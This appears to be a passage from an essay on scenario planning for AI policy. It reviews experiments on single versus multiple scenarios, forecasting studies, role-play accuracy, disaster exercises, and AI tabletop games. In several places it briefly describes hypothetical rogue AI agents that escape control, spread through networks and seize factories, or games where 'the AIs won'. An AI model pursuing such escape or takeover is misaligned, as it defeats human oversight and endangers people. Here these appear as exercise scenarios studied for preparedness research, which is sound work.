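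Outside review has a different weakness. Reviewers can improve a scenario by finding missing steps and implausible motives, but experts can commit the fallacy too. When Tversky and Kahneman gave doctors descriptions of patients, an average of 91% rated a likely and an unlikely symptom together as more probable than the unlikely one alone. Reviewers also read the story before they judge it, like the people in Istanbul who read about Poland. Their corrections can make the problem worse. A lawyer who fills gaps in a case with guesses about the motive may make it more persuasive, although each guess can only lower the chance that the whole account is true. Similarly, a hundred reviewers who help to smooth out a story may raise its apparent probability more than its actual probability.

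A team could instead measure the effect by splitting its reviewers into two groups at random. The first would see only the main outcome and its date, and the second would read the whole scenario. Both would then estimate the probability of that outcome. If the first group averaged 10% and the second 30%, the scenario would have raised the estimate by 20 points, and the team could ask the second group which facts had persuaded them. This is the Istanbul design, except that both groups judge the same outcome, so a higher estimate is not necessarily an error.

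The AI Futures Project's other answer to anchoring is to propose policies that would also work in many other plausible futures, and to write more scenarios with different starting conditions. Such policies don't correct the inflated probability, but they can make it matter less. Suppose a vivid scenario triples the estimated chance of AI failure in the city with AI-run water pumps. If the true chance is 10%, the city would install the untested manual controls anyway, so the mistake costs nothing. If the true chance is 3%, the city believes it is 9% and spends £2 million on controls that avert £0.9 million of damage on average.

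## What do studies show about using one scenario or several?

The experiments on Linda, the firefighters and the football match measured people's beliefs, not their choices. Fewer researchers have studied people using scenarios to make decisions.

### One scenario in the morning, several in the afternoon

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) is the closest comparison of one scenario with several. The researchers ran three workshops, each a day long, on freight transport in the United States, at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency. The agencies faced real decisions about highways, rail lines and ports for the next 30 years. They invited experts, such as owners of haulage companies, transport executives and government planners, and told them that their advice would inform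 the agencies' plans.

A few days beforehand, each expert filled in an online questionnaire. At the state department and the port, it asked whether the agency should make each proposed investment and how confident the expert was in that advice. Each expert then received a brochure about one of three or four scenarios. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, but made sure that each scenario's group had a similar mix of haulage firms, planners and others.

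In the morning, each group of 10 to 15 experts watched a film about its scenario and discussed what the region would need in that future. To vote, each expert divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in the scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. Then the experts answered the questionnaire again. In the afternoon, they watched the films for all the scenarios, heard each group explain its votes, and discussed which investments were useful in most of the futures and wasteful in none. They then answered the questionnaire a last time.

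The agencies were using the workshops to collect advice, so the researchers could not have a control group, such as experts who discussed the investments for a day without scenarios. People often answer a question differently the second time, and a day with well-informed colleagues could also change their minds. The number of changed answers is therefore hard to interpret, but the direction of the changes is more informative.

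At the port, which was considering 15 investments, the experts had changed 288 of 404 judgments by lunchtime, counting changes in confidence as well as changes of mind. Overall, 47.2% of these changes made the judgment more favourable to the investment, compared with 62.9% for investments that the expert's group had found useful in its scenario. For investments the group had found wasteful, 68.6% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 52.8% overall. The results at the state transport department were similar.

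Each expert was randomly assigned a scenario to read, but the questionnaire asked about the next 30 years, not about the scenario. The advice an agency received after experts had read one scenario therefore depended partly on chance. Support for building the training colleges would probably rise if a ministry gave its officials only the British Transformation Economy scenario, and fall if it gave them only Slow Burn.

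The effect was moderate, though. The difference between 47.2% and 62.9% is about one changed judgment in six, and more than a third of the changed judgments about useful investments still went against those investments. Some of the effect may have come from the experts wanting to look consistent, because they had just voted with poker chips in front of their colleagues.

Experts who were already certain changed about 36% of their judgments after one scenario, while the others changed more than 70%. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that a scenario may have to be highly elaborate, with convincing arguments about how it could come about, to influence senior executives who know their industry well. If they are right, that would be a reason to write detailed scenarios, but they did not vary the amount of detail. They also point out that the study's design may explain the difference, because someone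 who is already certain that an investment is good cannot become more certain, so a scenario that supports the investment leaves their answer unchanged.

### What several scenarios changed

After the one-day workshop at the port, the experts had changed seven in ten of their original judgments, but their average confidence was almost the same, at 81.4% compared with 81.1% before. At the state transport department, the spread of answers from "highly certain" to "highly uncertain" did not change reliably either. Phadnis and colleagues conclude that using several scenarios does not generally make experts more or less confident. Nobody can tell yet whether 81% was too high, because the investments are meant to be judged over 30 years.

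The experts' advice at the state department did change somewhat. They favoured investment in 274 of 343 judgments (80%) before the workshop and in 249 (73%) afterwards. Some projects may have looked good only in the future the experts had in mind when they arrived, but a day of discussion might also have exposed faults in the projects without any scenarios.

The most useful result for choosing between depth and breadth comes from the federal agency, where 27 experts recommended one of four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and highway corridors. The strategies ranged from carrying out specific projects, the least flexible, to setting aside money for that kind of infrastructure and deciding later how to spend it, the most flexible.

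| Strategy | Share of recommendations before | Share after several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Least flexible (specific projects) | 65% | 50% |
| Second least flexible | 15% | 15% |
| Second most flexible | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible (money set aside) | 7% | 11% |

The experts moved in the same direction as the tax office's director, who asked for a break clause after reading four futures. But at this workshop the researchers compared only answers given before the first scenario with answers given after the last, so a single scenario might have produced the same shift. The discussion leaders had also just asked the experts to pick out investments that were useful in most futures, which is practice in reasoning that favours flexibility. The statistical test treated the 351 answers as independent, but they came from only 27 people, and one persuaded expert could change 13 of them. The result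 is therefore less certain than it looks.

It is also unclear whether the shift was an improvement. Keeping options open usually has a cost, which the workshop did not estimate. Half of the recommendations still favoured specific projects, which may have been sensible. American civil engineers had recently graded the country's roads "poor", and an expert who thinks a road will need replacing whatever happens has no reason to wait.

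### Wider ranges or more confidence?

Phadnis and colleagues reviewed the earlier literature and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, all of them done with students. Two of the three seemed to contradict each other.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested how scenarios affect the ranges people put around their forecasts. His business students chose issues that mattered to a company's strategy, such as its profit margin or market share, and gave a best guess and a range for each. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges, which suggests they had become less sure.

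Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had 186 students forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over the next fifty years. Before forecasting, the students read no scenario, one scenario or two conflicting scenarios about how the quantity might change. Reading any scenario made them more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

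Differences in design could explain this. Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group that read nothing. Schoemaker did not, so his students might have widened their ranges just because they were answering a second time. His students were also more familiar with their subject. People who know little about murder in Chicago learn something from even a short scenario and may reasonably feel better prepared to forecast, whereas people who know a business well may learn mainly that more can go wrong than they had allowed for.

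The researchers also measured different things. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished confidence, which people report as a rating, from uncertainty, which appears in the width of their ranges. In their experiment, the number and type of scenarios affected uncertainty, but people who read two scenarios were as confident as those who read one. Confidence and uncertainty can also rise together. Suppose an official expects unemployment of between 5% and 7% in 2030 and is fairly confident. After reading two scenarios, the official expects between 4% and 11% and is very confident, having thought about it more carefully. Schoemaker would record that the official had become less sure, while a researcher using ratings would record that the official had become more sure.

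Phadnis and colleagues instead measured how sure experts were of a recommendation, so their result does not contradict the other two. A planner can widen the range for future freight traffic and remain just as sure that a bridge needs replacing, because it is worth replacing at any level of traffic in that range. Confidence in the recommendation is probably the measure that matters most to officials who have to choose, though a wider range is valuable if a decision depends on its extremes.

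Schoemaker proposed that scenarios work by using one bias to counteract another. People usually estimate ranges that are too narrow. A story about an extreme outcome makes that outcome seem likelier than it is, through the conjunction fallacy, and this widens the range to something more realistic. If he is right, it would sometimes be useful that detail makes an outcome seem likelier.

Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, report that their own similar experiment did not produce the same result, and that Phadnis and colleagues did not replicate it either. Schoemaker objected to the second point. In their reply, Derbyshire and colleagues agree with him that his 1993 experiments never directly tested whether the conjunction fallacy was the cause, but defend their description of the freight workshops. Schoemaker's objection seems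 fair, since the freight experts never gave ranges, so their answers are hardly evidence about what widens ranges. Derbyshire and colleagues' own experiment is stronger evidence, but it leaves open whether scenarios widen ranges in some other way.

### Opposite scenarios side by side

Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) found in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* that people's forecasts for one scenario depend on whether they have also read another. Officials who test the training scheme against the British set may therefore give a different estimate of how many people would apply for it in Transformation Economy if they have also read Augmented Growth, though the estimate should not depend on that.

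*Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020) reports two experiments in which people forecast the demand for products and the level of a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario would come true. Some saw only that scenario, and others also saw the opposite one. People who saw both made more positive forecasts for the best case and more negative forecasts for the worst case, which the paper calls a contrast effect. They were also more confident in their forecasts.

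Suppose officials who read only the Transformation Economy scenario expect it to bring 300,000 applications for retraining, while officials who also read Augmented Growth expect Transformation Economy to bring 400,000. The second group would budget for a third more places in the same scenario. The contrast would also make the scenarios look further apart than they are, so officials might pay too much for flexibility.

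It isn't necessarily a mistake, because people's forecasts are often too cautious about extremes, and in that case 400,000 might be closer to the truth. But the improvement would be accidental, and its size would depend on which other scenarios are in the set. Planners can avoid the problem by copying the freight workshops, where each group assessed the investments in its own scenario before hearing about the others.

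### Worse forecasts and worse production plans

In another experiment, scenarios led people to worse decisions. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, asked 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey to forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets. The students saw graphs of demand over the past 20 weeks, then divided a factory's capacity of 750 units among the six products.

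The researchers generated the graphs so that demand for every product varied randomly around 125 units a week, with no trend, so the best forecast was always 125. One group saw only the graphs. The other two groups also read a short optimistic scenario and a short pessimistic one for each product, mildly worded for one group and strongly worded for the other. In one pair, good reviews and a fair price might raise demand for a phone, while a dispute with the supplier of a key part might lower it.

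| | Average forecast error (units) | Expected sales from the production plan (units) |
|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 665 |
| Mildly worded scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Strongly worded scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

Students who read scenarios made forecast errors about 40% larger than those who did not, and their production plans were worse as a result. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with those from standard forecasting software and kept the rest of their reasoning, the two groups' plans no longer differed significantly. The software's average error was 10.7 units, and the best plan for sales, which makes 125 of each product, would be expected to sell 696 units.

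People who forecast from a graph tend to give too much weight to the latest point. If last week's demand was ten units above the product's average, the students without scenarios forecast about 11 units too high, and the students with scenarios about 15. Goodwin and colleagues infer that the students paid attention to the scenario that agreed with the latest movement (the reviews after a good week, the supplier dispute after a bad one) and discounted the other.

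The scenarios did not make the students more cautious either. Each student estimated the chance that demand would fall within 5% of their forecast, and the researchers used these answers to work out how much variation each student expected. Only six of the 408 estimates of variation were too high, and students with scenarios underestimated the variation about as much as students without.

The scenarios in this experiment could not have helped, because demand was random and the stories contained no information about it, whereas a real manager can learn something from a supplier dispute. The result shows what happens when people read contrasting stories alongside a stream of recent data. Officials who follow AI are in a similar position. After an impressive new model they may find Take-Off convincing and neglect Slow Burn, and after a disappointing one they may do the reverse. Contrasting scenarios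 would then strengthen whatever the latest news suggests, although their writers intended the opposite.

Wording may matter more to people who read a single scenario. In the factory experiment, strongly worded pairs had about the same effect as mildly worded ones. Önkal and colleagues describe a later experiment in which each person saw a software forecast and either an optimistic or a pessimistic scenario. Strong wording did affect forecasts in that experiment, possibly because strong optimism and strong pessimism roughly cancel out only when people read both. The two experiments used different tasks, so this is only a hint, but it fits the worry that a gripping style could give a lone scenario like *AI 2027* more influence than its arguments justify.

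### Choosing plans that hold up

The experiment most favourable to scenarios, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017), compared them with forecasts. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery that had several goals and a very uncertain future. They all used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many strategies, but it presented the future to some as scenarios and to others as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of uncertainty. The researchers think this was largely because the scenario group paid more attention to the worst futures.

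People who write scenario sets hope for this kind of effect, and the researchers observed it in people's choices. But a robust strategy is not always better. Suppose heavy fishing earns £10 million a year if the fish stay healthy and nothing if they collapse, while light fishing earns £7 million either way. If the chance of collapse is 40%, light fishing earns £1 million more on average. If it is 10%, light fishing earns £2 million less and is worthwhile only if a collapse would do damage beyond the lost income. So drawing attention to the worst case helps people who would otherwise neglect it and harms people who already give it enough weight. A group given both the scenarios and the probabilities might have chosen best.

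*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced the *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. For example, a plan that keeps 200 of 600 people in work sounds better than one in which 400 of 600 lose their jobs, but they are the same plan. Scenario planning also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did.

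However, Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated the quality of their own decisions. Such ratings are unreliable. In the factory experiment, students who read scenarios rated them above four out of five for usefulness in forecasting, even though their forecasts were worse than those made without scenarios. Participants also praised the AI scenario workshops, where nobody tested their decisions. The result on framing is stronger because it does not depend on what the students thought of the method.

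Companies that have done well often keep the same strategy for too long. Derbyshire and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two groups did the same task, but one saw figures showing that the organisation had performed well and the other saw figures showing that it had performed badly. The group that saw good results was slower to see that the strategy had to change. *Overcoming strategic persistence* tests scenarios as a remedy, using a business simulation game that players could win only by switching strategy. Analysing several scenarios helped players switch, mainly by building their belief in a new strategy, though how well it worked depended on how they had been performing.

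Unlike most of the other experiments, this one had a known right answer, and scenarios moved people towards it. But switching strategies was always the better choice in this game. If the old strategy had remained the best, the same analysis might have persuaded players to abandon it. To show that scenarios improve judgment rather than just make people more willing to change, researchers would need to run both versions of the game and find that scenarios make players switch more often only when they should.

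### Do organisations that use scenarios do better?

Experiments last hours or days, so researchers have also studied organisations that use scenarios in their ordinary work. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, surveyed 170 people from ten American organisations before and after they took part in scenario projects. Participants chose two uncertainties as axes, the research team wrote up the four resulting scenarios, and participants then judged the risk and return of their main decisions in each.

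Afterwards, they described their decision-making as more intuitive, relying more on hunches and feelings. The survey did not measure whether their decisions improved. The change might be good if the scenarios had given them relevant experience to draw on, and bad if their hunches came from how vivid the stories were. A comparison group of 44 people also answered both surveys, but these were simply volunteers and may have differed from the others in many ways.

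Evidence about profits has a more serious problem. According to Phadnis and colleagues, a 2001 field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis linked scenario planning with faster growth, higher return on capital and higher profits. But strong companies may be more likely to take up scenario planning, since they have the staff and time for it.

This could produce a large difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 profitable companies use scenarios, and 20 of 100 struggling ones do. Then 75% of the companies that use scenarios are profitable (60 of 80), compared with 33% of those that don't (40 of 120). Scenario users would be more than twice as likely to be profitable even if scenarios had no effect on profits.

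Some other factor could also cause both scenario use and higher profits. In 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies reported using scenarios, and companies that planned further ahead used them more. Companies that plan far ahead are probably concentrated in particular industries, such as oil and mining, so a link between scenarios and profits might only reflect how those industries were doing at the time. Following each company before and after it adopts scenarios would solve some of these problems, but not all. A company may adopt scenarios because a better chief executive has arrived, who would have raised profits anyway, or after a disastrous year, when some recovery is likely whatever it does.

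Phadnis and colleagues add that companies rarely publish how they make strategy, that each practises scenario planning in its own way, and that the results of a big decision depend on many things besides how the company made it. Studies of profits are therefore unlikely to settle whether scenarios help. They are even less likely to settle whether one scenario or several help more, because that would require enough companies that use one and enough that use several, all in the same industry and with the same budget for scenarios.

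### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies compared one long scenario with a set of scenarios that took the same effort. In each study that varied the number of scenarios, the people who saw more of them also received more material. At the freight workshops, the experts who considered several scenarios had already spent a morning on one. The extra afternoon of thought might explain what changed, because no comparison group spent the whole day on one scenario.

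The scenarios were also much shorter than *AI 2027*. Those in the factory experiment were a paragraph each, and the freight brochures were short enough to read before a workshop. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether detail helps after the first few pages. Most of them also gave people finished scenarios, but many of the benefits that Kokotajlo and others describe come from writing one. Goodwin and colleagues mention research in which people who made up their own scenarios were less overconfident than usual, which is a reason to expect different results for writers and readers.

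Experiments in this field are rare. Derbyshire and colleagues count 23 ways of creating scenarios and say that researchers have tested few of them. Derbyshire and colleagues' recent trial of the word "plausible" did not compare one scenario with several either. It is also unknown how long any of these effects last, or whether an organisation like Shell, which uses scenarios year after year, benefits more than people who attend one workshop.

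Researchers could still test this directly by giving officials the training scheme to improve and randomly assigning them to three groups. One group would read a single 40-page scenario, another would read four ten-page scenarios, and a control group would read 40 pages of ordinary briefing about AI and jobs. Writers would have the same number of working days to produce the single scenario as the set of four. After reading, each official would submit a revised scheme.

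A separate team that had seen none of the scenarios could score the schemes without waiting until 2030, by writing ten futures of its own and judging how well each scheme would work in them. Forecasters could estimate how likely the main features of those futures are, so that a scheme got more credit for working in a likely one. This would measure the officials' decisions rather than whether they enjoyed the exercise.

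One difficulty is that a trial would need many officials. If their schemes get scores out of 100 that typically differ from the average by 15 points, and the true difference between two groups is five points, the trial would need about 140 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In their reply, Derbyshire and colleagues accept another researcher's related warning that the effort needed rises quickly when an experiment tries to allow for different organisations and circumstances.

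Another difficulty is that if all 140 officials read the same detailed scenario, the trial would mostly test that scenario, which might fit the ten futures well or badly. Researchers would need several teams to write a detailed scenario each and several more to write a set each. Five detailed scenarios and five sets, each taking one researcher a month, would cost roughly $270,000 to write at Forethought's budget per head. That trial would compare depth and breadth only for a month's work. Repeating it with a year's work on each would cost about $3.2 million, roughly twice what *AI 2040* seems to have cost.

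## What have wargames and crisis exercises shown?

Nobody has run that trial, but armies, disaster agencies and AI researchers regularly have people act out a scenario and watch what they do. Like a detailed scenario, a wargame follows one situation closely, but its author doesn't decide how everyone reacts. Suppose the tax office's director asks colleagues to act out the detailed story of the helpline. The colleague playing the union leader hears that staff will soon take only calls about disputed debts and dead parents, and responds by calling a strike. The story's author had included training rooms and people quitting, but never thought of a strike.

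Contact Energy, an electricity company in New Zealand, got a surprise of this kind but didn't use it. The government was splitting up its own generating company, and Contact, a private rival, wanted to know how the new competitors would behave. Contact's executives played the competitors' managers in a series of trading simulations, but ignored the results because they contradicted what the executives believed. The executives then tried game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and found it no help. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, quotes one of Contact's managers, who said the role-playing had "already foretold the future".

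### Two hours, two turns

RAND, the research institute where Herman Kahn worked on scenarios, now runs exercises about AI crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that RAND ran four times in 2025 with different players.

One exercise is for 10 to 16 people, lasts two hours and needs no preparation. The players act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, an expert briefs them on a cyberattack that has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, and the facilitator leads them through their aims, their options and the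 likely consequences. They then settle on a recommendation to the president. A notetaker records the discussion.

The second turn is set a week later. The attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. The players decide what to recommend now and look back at their earlier advice.

Most of the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. Those who suspected China called the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly in case China also acted against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. A government cannot easily do all of these, so the players asked for a faster way to identify an attacker and looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible,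 such as isolating data centres that the attack might have reached. The first turn therefore served partly as a set of scenarios, since considering three possible culprits led the players to look for a robust plan.

RAND's exercise was not quite a wargame in the strict sense. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) uses the game designer Peter Perla's definition, in which players represent opposing sides and their decisions affect what happens. Nobody in the exercise played China or the AI, and the second turn followed a script whatever the players had advised in the first. The exercise could show which questions a committee would struggle with, but not how an opponent would respond to the committee's choices.

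### Do players react as real people would?

Players' reactions are useful evidence only if they resemble what real governments, companies or unions would do. Green tested this with six real conflicts that the participants were unlikely to recognise. He gave participants a description of each conflict and a list of three to six decisions the parties might have reached. Some participants read the material and picked the most likely decision. A group of 21 game theorists used their expertise to choose. Others, mostly students, acted out the conflict and reported the decision their group had reached.

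In a role-play of a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Players read their role and then a description of the dispute, and introduced themselves in character. The two sides arranged their own meetings. If they had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator, because a new employment law had a similar effect on the real negotiators. Eighteen of the 22 groups reached a result that matched the real agreement.

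| Conflict | Picking at random | Reading only | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists protest over government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A manufacturer proposes a sales partnership | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steel company's managers consider new plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company's board decides about a harmful drug | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
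| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

People who only read about a conflict did no better on average than chance, while role-players were right more than twice as often as readers. Most of the game theorists' advantage over readers comes from the drug company case, in which one board made the decision with no opponent present. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, pointed out in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) that in the other five conflicts the game theorists were right 28% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 61% for role-play. He thought the study's design had favoured the game theorists.

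Armstrong was not a neutral critic, since his own earlier experiments had supplied the role-play results for four of the six conflicts. But the two conflicts that Green tested himself, the steel company and the nurses, gave similar results. The readers were a weaker comparison, because they had no special knowledge of the disputes and most were students. Green's later work partly addresses this weakness. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) covers eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. Role-play was right 62% of the time, game theorists 31% and students who only read about the conflicts 32%. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds experts who used no formal method and were right about one time in three. Forecasters who systematically compared each conflict with similar past ones were right 45% of the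 time.

A bigger problem for AI planning is that Green's participants chose from a short list that always contained the right answer. The disputes were also short, involved only a few people, and concerned familiar things such as pay. Nobody can list the possible outcomes of a negotiation between the United States and China over superintelligence. The 64% is therefore no guide to how accurate an AI wargame would be. The gap between reading and playing is more likely to apply to AI, because an author who decides alone how a rival will respond is doing much the same as the readers did.

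This gap matters most for long scenarios. If a detailed scenario depends on five separate decisions by governments or companies in conflict, the chance of getting all five right is about 0.2% at the readers' 28% accuracy and about 11% at the role-players' 64%. Even 11% is low, but most similar scenarios may need only one or two of the five.

### What a game can establish

Military gamers claim less for their method than one might expect from Green's numbers. Rubel (2014), in *Wargaming for Innovation*, calls wargames "revelatory and indicative, not predictive and prescriptive". Commanders can learn from a game that a problem exists and where it lies, but not what will happen or what to do. *Trends in Modern War Gaming* likewise finds that a game's value lies neither in prediction nor in the outcomes of particular moves.

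Rubel warned in an earlier article that games can produce valid knowledge or "valid-looking garbage", and that users need principles to tell the two apart. The most common way to get garbage is to mistake the designer's assumption for a finding. Many players in RAND's exercise concluded that if a rogue AI had caused the attack, an effective response might be nearly impossible, because the agents had already spread so far. But the scenario's writers had decided how far the agents spread. The players' conclusion therefore applies only if a government notices the agents this late, and the exercise doesn't show how likely that is.

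The players' wish to know who was responsible is better evidence. The writers deliberately left out the culprit, so the question was bound to come up, but nobody had told the players that their preferred responses would conflict.

Games may also change the people who play them. Perla and McGrady argue in *Why Wargaming Works* that a successful game makes its participants better able to face real challenges as decision-makers. If so, an exercise can be worthwhile even when its organisers learn nothing new. Testing this claim would require comparing the later decisions of officials who had played with those of similar officials who had not. Participants' praise would not be enough, as the factory experiment showed.

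### Hurricanes, smallpox and flu

Three American exercises became famous because of what happened after them. For each, the practical questions are whether anyone acted on what they learned and whether a different scenario would have taught them something else.

In July 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gathered hundreds of officials in Baton Rouge to plan for a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that pushed water over the levees around New Orleans. The planners estimated that more than 60,000 people would die. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded most of the city and killed well over a thousand people. The exercise had produced draft plans for rescue and shelter, but the plan for moving people without cars was unfinished, partly because FEMA had postponed follow-up work for lack of money. Louisiana had improved its plan for getting drivers out, but mainly because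 of the enormous traffic jams during a real evacuation for Hurricane Ivan in September 2004.

Participants would have learned much the same lesson about transport from an exercise with a different storm, since people without cars need buses whatever floods the city. But in Katrina, several floodwalls broke before the water reached the top, and an exercise about a broken wall could have led engineers to inspect the walls. They had no reason to do so after an exercise in which water poured over them.

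Dark Winter, in June 2001, was closer to RAND's format. Former senior officials played the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president, while terrorists spread smallpox in three states. The country had about 12 million doses of vaccine, and the players ran out. Later that year the government ordered enough vaccine for the whole population. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million troops and a similar number of health workers. The military largely carried out its part, but fewer than 40,000 civilian health workers accepted the vaccine.

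Dark Winter may have contributed to these decisions, but the 11 September attacks and letters containing anthrax followed within four months, and either could explain a sudden interest in biological weapons. The anthrax letters also show the limits of a single scenario. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so officials needed antibiotics and a way to trace contaminated post rather than smallpox vaccine.

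Dark Winter also depended heavily on its assumption that each patient would infect ten others, which critics thought far too many. Starting from 100 patients, two rounds of infection at that rate produce 11,000 new cases. If each patient infects three others, two rounds produce 1,200, and vaccinating the people around each case looks much more promising. Players given the lower number might have asked for more contact tracers before asking for more vaccine. Repeating the exercise with the same number would not have revealed that possibility.

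The third exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. The Department of Health and Human Services tested how federal agencies, a dozen states and many hospitals would respond to a fictional new strain of flu that reached Chicago from China and was forecast to kill 586,000 Americans. Officials were confused about who was in charge, had no clear source of emergency money, and found that the country could not quickly make enough masks and ventilators. A draft report listed these problems in October. Covid-19 reached the United States about three months later and exposed the same problems.

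Three months is too short to build factories, so the lack of masks in early 2020 does not prove that officials ignored the exercise. In that time they could have settled who was in charge, though. A coronavirus scenario would probably have led to the same conclusions about masks and money, but it might also have drawn attention to testing. Laboratories already know how to test for flu, whereas the United States spent the first weeks of the covid epidemic without a reliable, widely available test.

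All three exercises revealed weaknesses, such as missing buses or masks, that would matter in many similar scenarios. Most of these weaknesses would have come up in a rougher scenario too. Money for follow-up was often missing. Finishing the transport plan would have been a better use of FEMA's budget than making Hurricane Pam more detailed.

These cases are a biased sample, however. People remember Pam and Crimson Contagion because similar disasters followed soon after. Governments also run many exercises about disasters that never come, and few people later check whether those were worthwhile. The three famous cases are therefore weak evidence of how often an exercise's scenario matches what later happens.

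### Playing out the arrival of advanced AI

*AI 2027* is based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, and Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the project to the American military's war games about Taiwan. Readers can't easily tell which events came from the exercises and which came from the authors, so they can't check how much the players corrected the story.

One player recalls two of the group's later exercises ending in opposite ways. In one, an American government that was very worried about AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and capable government, and the AIs won easily. China had fewer chips and less influence, so it had little to offer the United States in return for a pause. Even friendly countries were afraid to support its proposal.

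The group would have missed this lesson about bargaining power if it had run only the American version. But each version was played once in that account, so chance could explain part of the difference. Whoever plays the AI draws its goals at random, and these may or may not be goals its makers would want. One organiser also thought that China's player could have bargained harder. It would take more runs to tell how much of the result came from China's weak position, one player's caution or an unlucky draw.

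*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI, takes the opposite approach. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) explains that the game came out of a survey of ways to think about AI futures. Avin found that novels have to entertain and that experts predict poorly, partly because each sees only part of the problem. He thought role-play was the most promising tool if it was realistic, drew on many fields and relied on data.

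Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on the experience of facilitators who ran the game 43 times over four years. The patterns they report include races that make the world less stable, international agreements that are hard to maintain, and crises that suddenly change the direction of AI development. One unusual group of players cannot explain a pattern seen across 43 games. But the patterns are facilitators' impressions, and a facilitator may remember three dramatic collapses of an agreement better than ten games in which one held. Counting how many agreements players reached, and how many survived to the end, would give much stronger evidence, though only about what happens under the game's rules, which the same people wrote.

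Since 2025, RAND has run more of these exercises than anyone else whose results are public. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) says it has run hundreds. Girven, one of the researchers, says the goal is preparedness and that each run "adds data".

The data are mostly the players' stated priorities, which depend heavily on the scenario. The 50 players of Robot Insurgency faced a cyberattack, and they wanted faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure and a response plan. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 players faced a pandemic from an AI-designed virus. Their highest priority was better detection of new diseases. A government that ran only one of these scenarios, however often, would end up with a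 list of priorities for that crisis.

The requests that recur when the scenario changes are more interesting. In 2026 RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila ran exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the scenario, in which criminals use a government-funded AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was, so they wanted an independent way to check. The American players had also wanted their government to be able to analyse AI models quickly. Both scenarios involved cyberattacks and both were run with RAND's method, so this is weaker evidence than agreement between very different scenarios, but it is a better reason to build that capacity than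 either exercise alone.

The European officials' behavior also provided evidence beyond their opinions. Because nobody had agreed in advance when a wave of AI attacks becomes a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. An observer could time this delay, then give another group a written threshold and see whether it responded sooner.

The same approach would work for Robot Insurgency. RAND could tell half of its groups at the start who was behind the attack, withhold this from the others, and ask independent judges to compare the recommendations. If the informed groups gave no better advice, a faster way to identify attackers would be worth less than the players thought. RAND plans to look for trends once it has enough runs of a single scenario, and says it will then be able to judge which policies are best. More runs will show reliably what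 players recommend, but judging whether those recommendations are good needs a comparison like this one.

### One game many times, or many games once?

Repeating a game reveals issues that do not come up every time. All four groups in Robot Insurgency discussed who was behind the attack, but only two discussed how the public might react. If an issue comes up in half the runs, a single run has a 50% chance of missing it, while the chance that four runs all miss it is only 6%. Repeats also show whether a result depends on who is playing. In one of RAND's four groups, only one of the 12 players was a current or former official, while another group consisted entirely of officials.

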